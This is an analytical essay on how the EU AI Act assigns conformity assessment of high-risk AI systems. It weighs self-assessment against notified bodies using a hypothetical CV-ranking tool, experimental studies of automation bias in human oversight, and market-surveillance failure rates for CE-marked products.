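The European Union has taken a small step in that direction. Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but it can no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business, because the Commission assigns the work.

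This applies only where the Act already requires a third-party assessment, so for now it will mostly concern biometric systems. A large company that builds a hiring tool on its own model will come under the AI Office's supervision but will still assess the tool itself.

### The gaps in product law

Jacobs and colleagues show that the Act's provisions for outside assessment have gaps even for AI in regulated products, where advocates of such assessment seem to have got their way. For each product law in Annex I, Section A, as it stood before the 2026 amendments, they mapped which assessment procedures the law allows for each type of product.

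The first gap comes from the rule that an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment under its own law. Legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind and judged each product's risk on that basis. Adding AI to a product that was harmless enough to need no outside assessor may make it more dangerous without changing its legal category. The TÜV Association raised this problem in its comments on the 2021 draft. The final Act kept the rule, although its recitals acknowledge that AI can bring risks that product laws don't address.

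A few product laws partly make up for this. The machinery regulation, for example, requires an outside assessor for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. Most other product laws have no such provision.

Under EU law, most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. Because no law requires third-party assessment of such software, it isn't high-risk under the product route, so that route doesn't subject it to Article 14's oversight requirement. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably didn't intend this, and they call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 amendments to Article 6 did not make.

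Some manufacturers, including some makers of toys and boats, can avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, the original Act might have excluded their products from the high-risk category, because it did not strictly require a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued for the broader reading, under which these products are high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. The amended Article 43 seems to settle the point in their favour, because it provides that classification as high-risk does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. The oversight requirement then applies to these products, but the manufacturer may still be the only one to check compliance.

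The last gap is in what the outside assessor examines. EU product laws draw on a common set of procedures, labelled Modules A to H. Manufacturers of some protective equipment use Modules B and C. Under these, a notified body examines the type of product once, and the manufacturer then checks for itself that production matches the approved type. Modules F and G rely on checks of finished products. None of these four modules requires an audit of the quality management system.

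Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection, which may be enough for a helmet, is not enough for AI, because it can't establish how a system will behave if it keeps learning or if nobody can fully explain its output. The assessor also needs to know how the organisation responds when the system's behaviour changes. I think their argument also applies to human oversight, since users who check every warning in the first month may stop checking by the sixth.

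The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added the missing audit but removed the Act's own rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would only reverse the problem, because under Module H, which relies on quality assurance, an assessor could approve the organisation without testing the AI. The European Union avoided this in the final text, published a week after their article. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the rules on documentation and tests, and applies the rules on periodic audits.

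As a result, an AI system in a medical device that goes to a notified body will face a much fuller check of its oversight measures than the CV tool will. Even so, Jacobs and colleagues caution that completing an assessment procedure often doesn't justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement, and that the CE marking doesn't protect a provider from liability for a defective product.

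### Whether there will be enough assessors

The practical objection to third-party assessment is that there may be too few organisations to do it. In October 2025, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB's members are established certifiers with years of experience in software. If they expected a shortage for medical AI, where the Act builds on an existing system, a requirement covering hiring, credit and education would have been even harder to staff.

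Designation has been slow because many countries hadn't finished setting up the authorities responsible for it. In June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act's implementation, the status of the national authorities was clear in 9 of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. Austria had appointed neither its notifying authority nor its market surveillance authorities, so even a competent testing company in Vienna could not have obtained a designation at home. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it was also still planning guidelines on the competences that assessors need and on how to designate them.

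The European Union has since tried to speed up designation. A certifier that already works under product law can now use a single application and a unified assessment to obtain designation under the AI Act as well, where the product law provides for this. In the meantime, existing notified bodies can assess AI in the products they cover if they have passed checks on some of the Act's conditions for notified bodies. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

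According to the recitals, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. If it does expire then, a certifier will need its full designation before the first compulsory assessments, and any backlog at the notifying authorities will delay manufacturers.

Late standards make the shortage worse for biometrics. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight had not reached public consultation in early 2026, though the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. If there are no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessor from December 2027, all at about the same time.

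Advocates of outside assessment can reply that the shortage is partly a result of the policy. Certifiers hire and train people when they expect clients, and under the Act they have no reason to expect any from recruitment, credit or education. The Commission could change this under Article 43(6), but it would first need new codes for those uses. Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities would then have to approve the assessors, who would need staff able to judge whether a recruiter is really overseeing a ranked list. This could be feasible if the deadline were announced several years ahead, but a deadline next year would mostly leave companies waiting to be assessed.

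## The case that neither route can show that oversight works

Suppose an outside assessor spends a month on the CV tool, runs a trial with twenty recruiters and finds the oversight measures excellent. The Lyon firm then sells the tool to a retailer that receives 600 applications for a warehouse job and gives one recruiter an eight-hour day to deal with them, or 48 seconds each. Oversight at the retailer will probably be poor, even though the assessor did careful work and the firm built a good product.

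People who hold the third view think it matters little who assesses the system, because the provider and the notified body both examine it before sale, and oversight succeeds or fails later, in the organization that uses it. Some also doubt that people can oversee AI systems effectively even in good conditions.

### Whether people can do what the policies ask

Ben Green made the more radical argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands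 it and doesn't depend on it.

Green argued that the evidence supports none of the three. An agency can get round the first by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also found little support for the elements of meaningful oversight, because explanations can lead people to trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persisted in studies where people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

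Green's second argument is that when everyone assumes oversight works, a government can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have rejected, and blame the official at the screen when something goes wrong. He therefore proposed a much stricter requirement than describing an override button in a file. Before using any algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

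Much of Green's evidence comes from American courts and from experiments with simple prediction tasks. He acknowledges that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception and overrode many of its errors. He also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. Article 14 covers more than that. An overseer who misses individual errors might still notice a pattern after a month and stop the system.

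Two years later, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, asked what the human is there to do. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that policymakers fall into this trap when they worry about something an algorithm does badly and respond by adding a person to the process. The person may be no better at it, or may have been put there for some other reason.

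People can have many roles in such a process. The retailer's recruiter might be there to catch bad scores, to give rejected applicants somebody to complain to, or to take responsibility for the decision. A recruiter who handles complaints well may still never correct a score. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, which suggests that catching errors matters most. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, but the provider's declaration covers only the machine and the provider's plans for the person.

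Researchers have since tried to define effective oversight more precisely. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from May 2026, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this framework, that depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. There is also much more experimental evidence now than Green had.

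### What experiments have found

The experiment closest to the CV tool comes from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between applicants in twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task and played a game that measured trustworthiness. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

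About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The experiment doesn't show how often the professionals corrected the AI's errors, because it measured discrimination across all the choices and didn't plant individual mistakes.

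These overseers often disagreed with the AI. When it rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals disagreed partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and the AI's bias still influenced their decisions. So a high override rate is weak evidence of effective oversight, although a manager might take it as a sign that oversight is working well.

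Experiments in medicine do measure how often people correct errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

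*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system got steadily worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

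The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they rejected some of its correct answers. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they corrected 58% of the errors, compared with the half that tossing a coin would have corrected. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that they had noticed the decline.

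This is troubling because, under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect anomalies. But the set-up was artificial. A hospital system is unlikely to collapse within 40 cases, and the participants could not examine the patient. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which may have confused participants but should also have alerted them.

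Pooled results also link wrong advice to more mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, combined five studies, apparently including the mammogram experiment, and found that the odds of a mistake were nearly five times as high when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 4.89). The confidence interval runs from 2.14 to 11.18, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 2017 meta-analysis, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

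Other studies found much less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like their usual work. In a 2025 study, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts these dermatologists with its own participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

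The radiologists and the doctors listening to heart sounds were also doing tasks close to their normal work, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. Green's claim that people cannot reliably catch errors holds up fairly well, but "cannot reliably" could mean correcting anywhere from a fifth of them to well over half. That difference is large for a rejected applicant, and part of it depends on conditions that somebody controls.

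### What the provider controls and what the employer controls

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions, and an overseer has to meet all of them to be effective. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) builds on these conditions, though it describes the third as "agency". For the CV tool, responsibility divides roughly as follows:

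| Condition | What the Lyon firm can do | What is left to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the overseer can change the outcome | Build controls for rejecting a score or stopping the tool | Let recruiters use the controls without fear of punishment |
| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to judge the output | Show the reasons for a score, its uncertainty and the tool's known weaknesses | Choose people who understand the job, train them and give them time to read the CV |
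| Self-control: the overseer can stay attentive and act on their own judgement | Design a page that doesn't invite quick approval | Set workloads, breaks and other duties |
| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk | Make the task less tedious | Set targets and decide what to reward |

The firm has the most influence in the first two rows. Even there, a button that works in Lyon may be useless at the retailer if the manager has forbidden recruiters to press it. The EDPS cites Polish job centres where some local managers imposed much the same restriction on staff using an algorithm to sort unemployed people.

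Incentives may be the hardest part for a provider to influence. A recruiter who rejects the tool's top-ranked candidate and hires someone who leaves after a month has to explain that decision, while one who followed the ranking can blame the software. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system for fear that it will prove right. In interviews after the hiring experiment, participants also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. According to the researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms and objectives. If the retailer quietly prefers young men for warehouse work, its recruiters may not see a tool that ranks young men higher as faulty.

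*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating interface can encourage better intentions, but says designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

The AI Act deals with the right-hand column mainly through Article 26. The retailer must use the tool according to its instructions, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at work.

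These duties match the four conditions quite well, except for the last. "Authority" covers permission to override, and "support" could reasonably include enough time. Article 26 does not expressly limit the number of cases per overseer or forbid bonuses for speed. The retailer also signs no declaration, unlike the Lyon firm, so it never has to state that its recruiters are competent or have enough time.

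For comparison, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, asks whether each overseer has a maximum workload per shift, whether overseers can halt the whole system without reprisal, and whether the organisation rotates them between tasks. Only the organisation using the system can answer these questions. The checklist is a self-assessment, and the EDPS warns that it is not a formal compliance tool.

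If each of the four conditions held at 80% of employers, independently of the others, all four would hold at only 41%. Employers that meet one condition are probably more likely to meet the others, so the true figure would be higher.

### How much design and training can change

A provider can reply that the same experiments show that design can improve oversight. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify made-up tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. The figures are equivalent, but the students who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. The Lyon firm already has to state its tool's accuracy in the instructions, so it could give the figure as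 an error rate at no extra cost. This wouldn't solve the problem, because in a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, people with AI support still made more errors than people working alone, even though a warning gave some protection.

The firm could also hide each score until the recruiter has given an opinion. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of twelve classroom scenarios, and half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first had 1.91 times the odds of answering correctly. That would raise a success rate of 40% to about 56%.

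The same technique failed in the heart-sound experiment. When the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first gave a correct final answer 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Many seem to have had the right answer and given it up, since accuracy before seeing the AI's answer had not declined significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. The trainee teachers could check the advice against a written scenario, which may be easier than trusting one's own hearing over a system advertised as 96% accurate. Recruiters have a CV in front of them, so Yan's result might carry over better to them, but a trial is needed to confirm this.

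The evidence for explanations is weaker. In the poster on radiology, explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, and a meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cite found that they had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The three reasons under each score, probably the most impressive part of the Lyon firm's oversight chapter, may therefore do very little to improve oversight.

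Adding a second overseer, as the Act generally requires for remote biometric identification, should help if the two don't make the same mistakes. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people's performance at matching faces fell steeply when the AI was wrong. If each of two verifiers misses half of the false matches, and their misses are unrelated, 25% of the false matches will get past both. If seeing the same AI suggestion produces a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, that share rises to 37.5% under Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula.

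Training seems to help most when it directly exposes people to the system's failures, which, according to the EDPS, research has shown can reduce automation bias. Airport security does this on the job by projecting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. The Lyon firm could build a similar function that plants wrong scores, but the retailer would have to use it and make sure that no real applicant was harmed.

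Limiting workload is common sense, but the evidence for it is mixed. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias, while *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the role of time constraints ambiguous. More time probably doesn't help someone who doesn't intend to check.

Providers can also reply that Article 14 requires them to build a system that people can oversee effectively, but doesn't require them to ensure that every employer does so. This is a fair reading, and it rebuts the claim that a declaration about oversight is meaningless. But it doesn't excuse a design that even competent people can't oversee effectively. If trained recruiters with plenty of time still miss most of the bad scores, the tool itself is at fault, and a trial before sale could reveal that.

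The provider also has some responsibility for how the retailer uses the system. It must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it can easily foresee that a recruiter might have one day to review 600 applications. Its instructions could say that nobody should review more than 60 applications a day, in which case one recruiter would need ten working days for the warehouse job. Article 26 would oblige the retailer to follow the instructions, though the retailer might dispute the limit because it remains free to organise its own resources. The provider would also probably lose the sale to a competitor whose instructions ask only for "appropriate review".

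## How often CE-marked products fail when authorities check them

Nobody can yet observe how AI providers behave under that kind of commercial pressure. But manufacturers of toys, lamps and fridges have signed declarations of conformity for decades, and every year authorities buy some of these products and have them tested in laboratories. The results are the closest thing to a track record for self-assessment.

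A product can fail formally, because a marking, warning or document is missing or wrong, or substantively, because the product itself breaks a requirement. Press reports often combine the two in their headline figures. They also combine products that manufacturers may assess themselves with products that a notified body must assess.

### What recent EU campaigns found

Cheap electronics give the clearest view of self-assessment. The EU's RoHS directive limits lead, cadmium and eight other hazardous substances in electrical products, and its only compliance procedure is Module A, in which manufacturers check their own products. For a joint campaign, authorities in 13 countries picked 173 products with an average price of €10, mostly small gadgets such as fans, speakers and torches. According to the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*, 86 exceeded a limit,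 usually because of lead in the solder. Inspectors also found faults in the markings or documents of 41 products. In total, 91 products (53%) failed on at least one count.

Of the 91 products that failed, 86 failed in the laboratory and 41 failed on paper. This means 36 failed on both counts (86 + 41 − 91), 50 failed only in the laboratory and 5 failed only on paper, so formal faults add little to the overall failure figure.

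Radio-controlled toys did worse in the same round of tests. Authorities bought 88 of them, two-thirds online, at an average price of €40. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) reports that 53 (60%) broke EU limits on interference, mainly by transmitting outside their frequency band or too strongly. Authorities also found faulty warnings, markings or instructions on 61 toys. (The Commission gives this as 63% of the sample, but 61 out of 88 is 69%.) In total, 71 toys (81%) failed at least one of the two checks, 18 of them only because of their warnings, markings or instructions.

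EU law on radio equipment lets a manufacturer assess its own product against these limits if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The Commission doesn't report which route the manufacturers took. Most had probably assessed their own products, if they had done any assessment, because standards exist and notified bodies charge fees.

Shop scales had the worst result. Authorities bought 16 of them online. Two lacked a compulsory extra marking, and the laboratory tested the other 14. Only one passed, according to the European Commission's *EU tests reveal problems with non-automatic weighing instruments sold online* (2026). Twelve failed a test of immunity to electromagnetic fields, and many had weighing problems. But this result can't count against self-assessment, because a notified body examines the technical design of such instruments under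 the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/31/EU* (2014).

The same caution applies to barbecues, stoves and camping cookers that burn gas, which also need assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 appliances failed, 31 for performance and 23 for missing documents or markings. Outside assessment evidently doesn't keep every bad product off the market, although some of these sellers may never have approached a notified body. Unlike these campaigns, the testing industry has tried to compare self-assessment with outside assessment on similar products.

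An earlier round covered 16 kinds of product. *JACOP 2024 Final*, the report on that round, reports 268 failures among 407 products (66%), but the total includes dental implants, lifeboats and other products that need outside approval. The table below shows five kinds from that round that manufacturers assess themselves under EU rules on energy efficiency or electrical safety, alongside the campaigns already described.

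| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Products checked | Failed in the laboratory | Failed on papers or markings | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap electronics (hazardous substances) | Manufacturer | 173 | 86 | 41 | 91 (53%) |
| Radio-controlled toys | Usually the manufacturer | 88 | 53 | 61 | 71 (81%) |
| LED replacement tubes | Manufacturer | 58 | 48 | 31 | 50 (86%) |
| Household fridges | Manufacturer | 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 (11%) |
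| Electric motors | Manufacturer | 17 | 0 | 15 | 15 (88%) |
| Air conditioners | Manufacturer | 14 | 1 | 3 | 3 (21%) |
| Solid-fuel boilers | Manufacturer | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 (90%) |
| Shop scales sold online | Notified body | 16 | 13 of 14 | 4 | 15 (94%) |
| Gas appliances | Notified body | 74 | 31 | 23 | 54 (73%) |

Among the self-assessed products, the overall failure rate ranges from 11% for fridges to 90% for boilers. Some samples are tiny, but chance alone can't explain a gap that wide. The procedure was much the same throughout, so most of the difference must come from the products, their sellers and how inspectors chose which products to check.

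An overall failure rate can be misleading. All 17 electric motors met the efficiency requirements, but 15 failed because they lacked required product information. The boiler failures were more serious. Nine out of ten boilers failed in the laboratory, further tests didn't change the result, and authorities asked manufacturers to correct the performance values in their documents.

Correct papers are weak evidence that a product complies. Of the 132 electronic products with no formal faults, 50 (38%) exceeded a chemical limit. Of the 27 toys with correct papers, 10 (37%) failed in the laboratory. Formal faults were a useful warning sign, since 88% of the electronic products and 70% of the toys that had them also failed in the laboratory. An inspector with little time could reasonably start with the papers, but would miss many non-compliant products by checking nothing else.

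### Best sellers in the UK

The authorities that collected all these samples were largely looking for products likely to fail. For *Product Safety* (2023), by the UK's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), buyers instead chose popular products, using best-seller lists, customer reviews and shelf space in shops. They bought 50 models in each of 14 categories, half online and half in shops, between October 2021 and March 2022.

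Of the 700 products, 340 (49%) failed at least one requirement. OPSS judged that 81 products (12%) had faults that could cause harm. The other failing products had labelling or marking faults that probably wouldn't affect safety.

Of these products, the candles, cushions, cosmetics and button batteries fall under other rules and don't carry a CE marking. All 50 button batteries failed. Eight categories need the marking or its British equivalent, UKCA, and 205 of the 400 products in them failed.

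Manufacturers assess hair straighteners, kettles, phone chargers and table lamps themselves under British electrical safety rules, which derive from an EU directive. Of the 200 models in these four categories, 108 (54%) failed at least one check. Just over 40, or about a fifth, failed a physical test, according to OPSS's notes on each category.

Those physical failures varied in seriousness. Eight hair straighteners had no clear boundary between the handle and the hot surface, which OPSS considered a low risk. Seven kettles leaked from the lid when poured. But 18 of the 50 phone chargers broke open when the laboratory dropped them, exposing parts carrying 230 volts.

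Industry associations will find this study harder to dismiss than the EU campaigns, because the buyers weren't looking for suspicious goods. It may even understate the problem, since the laboratories tested these four categories only against the clauses that OPSS thought most important for safety, and a model that passed could still have broken another clause. Still, about four in five of these appliances passed the physical tests, even though no outside official had to approve them first.

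### Why these rates don't describe the market

OPSS warns that its figures can't be used to estimate national compliance, because best sellers aren't a random sample. The EU figures are even less representative, because inspectors look for bad products where they expect to find them. *JACOP 2024 Final* acknowledges that its results are not statistically representative, since each authority preselected products for its own market, generally according to risk.

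Some campaigns select products by risk twice. In a project on energy-using products, inspectors first chose models they considered risky and checked their documents. They then sent some models to the laboratory that had failed those checks and seemed likely to have technical faults as well. The *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024) from PROSAFE, an association of market surveillance authorities, states that the results reflect "targeted efforts" and don't give a statistically valid picture of the market.

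A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose shops and websites offer 10,000 models of phone charger. Established brands make 8,000 of them, of which 400 (5%) are unsafe. Little-known sellers offer the other 2,000, of which 1,000 (50%) are unsafe. The true failure rate is 1,400 out of 10,000, or 14%.

An inspector has money to test 100 chargers and sensibly buys 80 from unknown sellers and 20 from established brands. On average, 40 of the 80 fail and 1 of the 20, so the campaign reports a failure rate of 41%. The test results are correct, and the inspector has found many more dangerous chargers than a random sample would have. But 41% is nearly three times the true rate of 14%. To calculate the true rate from the test results, a reader would need to know each group's share of the market, which campaign reports don't normally include.

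Britain offers a real comparison. Alongside the study of best sellers, OPSS pays for tests of products that local officers choose, usually because something has raised a concern. In 2024–25, according to OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, 464 of 583 such products failed, or 80%. Cosmetics, which need no CE marking, push that total up, so it's better to compare similar goods:

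| Product | Failure rate among best sellers | Failure rate among products officers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | 43% (43 of 100 dolls and scooters) | 85% (117 of 138) |
| Electrical goods | 54% (108 of 200 mains appliances) | 67% (114 of 170) |

The failure rate for toys was roughly twice as high when officers chose products they suspected would fail. Targeting may not explain the whole gap, because the tests and the years also differed.

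The European Commission's *Market surveillance* page treats the large share of failures in 2024 checks as a sign that authorities are targeting their work better. If so, the published failure rate could rise for years even if the products on sale stayed the same.

Failure rates are also higher for products bought online. In the electronics campaign, 49 of 69 products from websites broke a chemical limit (71%), compared with 37 of 104 from shops (36%). In the 2024 round, overall failure rates were 77% online and 61% in shops. Goods that come straight from outside the EU look especially bad. In a customs operation that the European Commission (2026) described in January, more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronics broke EU product standards.

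But among the British best sellers the gap was small (52% online and 45% in shops), and the two groups had similar numbers of dangerous faults (42 and 39). This suggests that the kind of seller matters more than whether the product is sold online. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Enforcement of e-commerce articles* (2026) supports that reading. It found illegal levels of chemicals in 26% of articles from conventional online shops, 64% from online marketplaces, and 72% from "drop-shipping" stores, which hold no stock and have a supplier send the goods. The sample included some jewellery, which has no CE marking.

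Older evidence has the same weakness. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) for its proposed enforcement rules took its non-compliance data from the authorities' shared database, national reviews and joint campaigns. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Products sold on the European market* (2017) reports that inspections from 2010 to 2013 found that over 30% of toys, 40% of protective equipment and 55% of construction products fell short in some way. It also reports that the Commission acknowledged that nobody can say what share of all products is non-compliant.

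The Dutch auditors also cite two estimates from 2012 of the share of non-compliant products in the whole market. One is 10% to 20% for products under the EU's energy-efficiency rules, which manufacturers assess themselves, and the other is 5% to 10% for gas cookers. These are only estimates, but they are far below the rates that inspection campaigns report.

### Where self-assessment breaks down

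The Court of Audit examined the whole of the manufacturer's procedure to find out why bad products carry a CE marking, and it found problems at each stage.

The manufacturer first has to work out which laws and standards apply. Small firms and start-ups often don't know the legislation, and have to pay for copies of the standards. New designs may fall outside the standards. The auditors followed the case of a camping cooker with the gas cylinder beside the burner instead of underneath. After several serious accidents, the authority tested the cooker and found that it technically complied with the harmonised standard. People had put large pans on it, which overheated the cylinder, a risk the standard did not cover.

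Next, the manufacturer has to decide whether its product needs a notified body. The cooker needed one and carried a notified body's number, but when the auditors asked, that body said it had approved only a similar design.

Testing can be expensive. A toy manufacturer, for example, has to check every colour separately for heavy metals. Manufacturers told the auditors that they weigh such costs against the risk of an accident or an inspection, and the case for self-assessment depends on how they weigh them.

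Testing once isn't enough either. The auditors followed a toy with a component from China. The first batches complied, so the manufacturer gradually stopped checking incoming parts. The supplier then switched to a different raw material without the manufacturer noticing, and the toy ended up with far too much plasticiser. The original assessment may have been honest, but it was no longer accurate.

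Technical documentation comes next. Manufacturers prefer to keep it from competitors, so buyers rarely see it either.

Some traders sell CE-marked products that nobody has assessed. They buy a container of cheap goods, sell it on as fast as they can, and close the firm if anything goes wrong. It seems odd to call this a failure of self-assessment, but buyers can't tell from the CE mark whether a product was assessed.

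For *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* (2026), the Swedish Chemicals Agency checked 209 products, most of them low-cost, and found illegal levels of chemicals in 63 (30%). Of the products that broke the RoHS limits, 83% carried the CE marking. Even if all 63 were RoHS failures and all 146 other products had the marking, about 74% of marked products would have been within the limits, compared with 70% of the whole sample. Looking for the marking would therefore have improved a buyer's odds of getting a compliant product by at most four percentage points.

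The Swedish Chemicals Agency had already checked emergency supplies and child-safety products. It concluded in *Beredskapsvaror och varor som ska skydda barn* (2025) that the value of the CE marking seems to have eroded, and that many manufacturers apparently affix it without doing what the law requires.

### From toys to a CV tool

Applying a figure such as 53% to AI would be a mistake. The Lyon firm has an address, a reputation and a few business customers who can complain or cancel, and it has to enter its tool in an EU database. Its declaration should therefore be more reliable than an anonymous importer's marking on a €10 fan. The Swedish results for conventional online shops and the lower failure rates in physical shops support this.

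It is hard to tell how much more reliable self-assessment is when the firm is easy to find. Only about a third of the radio-controlled toys came from China, and most of the others came from the EU, the US and the UK. Price and country of manufacture made no apparent difference among the shop scales. Nine of the ten heating boilers failed, although people usually buy boilers from sellers they can identify. A firm that is easy to find has a reason to take care, but it may still not test its products properly.

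Self-assessed compliance with oversight requirements is also less reliable because customers press sellers only about faults they can see. An employer will soon notice if the CV tool is slow, but it probably won't notice that its recruiters overlook good applicants, and the applicants aren't the ones paying for the tool. Poor oversight is as hard for buyers to see as lead in solder, which was the most common fault in the electronics campaign.

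The biggest difference is that RoHS sets a maximum concentration for lead, while Article 14 sets no such limit for human oversight. A manufacturer can have a laboratory check a sample against the lead limit, and an inspector can repeat the measurement years later. The lack of a measurable limit should make declarations about oversight less reliable than declarations about lead.

The missing limit will also affect what inspectors find, but in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 providers have declared their CV tools compliant, but recruiters can't effectively oversee 40 of the tools. An inspector can easily prove a violation if a tool has no way to reject a score, which might be true of 5. For the other 35, the inspector would have to show that the design, and not a careless employer, caused the poor oversight, and that the law required something better. The authority might publish a failure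 rate of 5% when the true rate was 40%. Early official figures for AI could therefore look much better than those for toys even if the declarations were less reliable.

Formal faults will be easier to prove, so they may well make up most of the failures in those early figures. The results for electric motors suggest that a high rate of missing documents would be poor evidence of whether people can oversee the systems. A low rate would not be very reassuring either, because more than a third of the toys and electronic products with correct papers failed laboratory tests.

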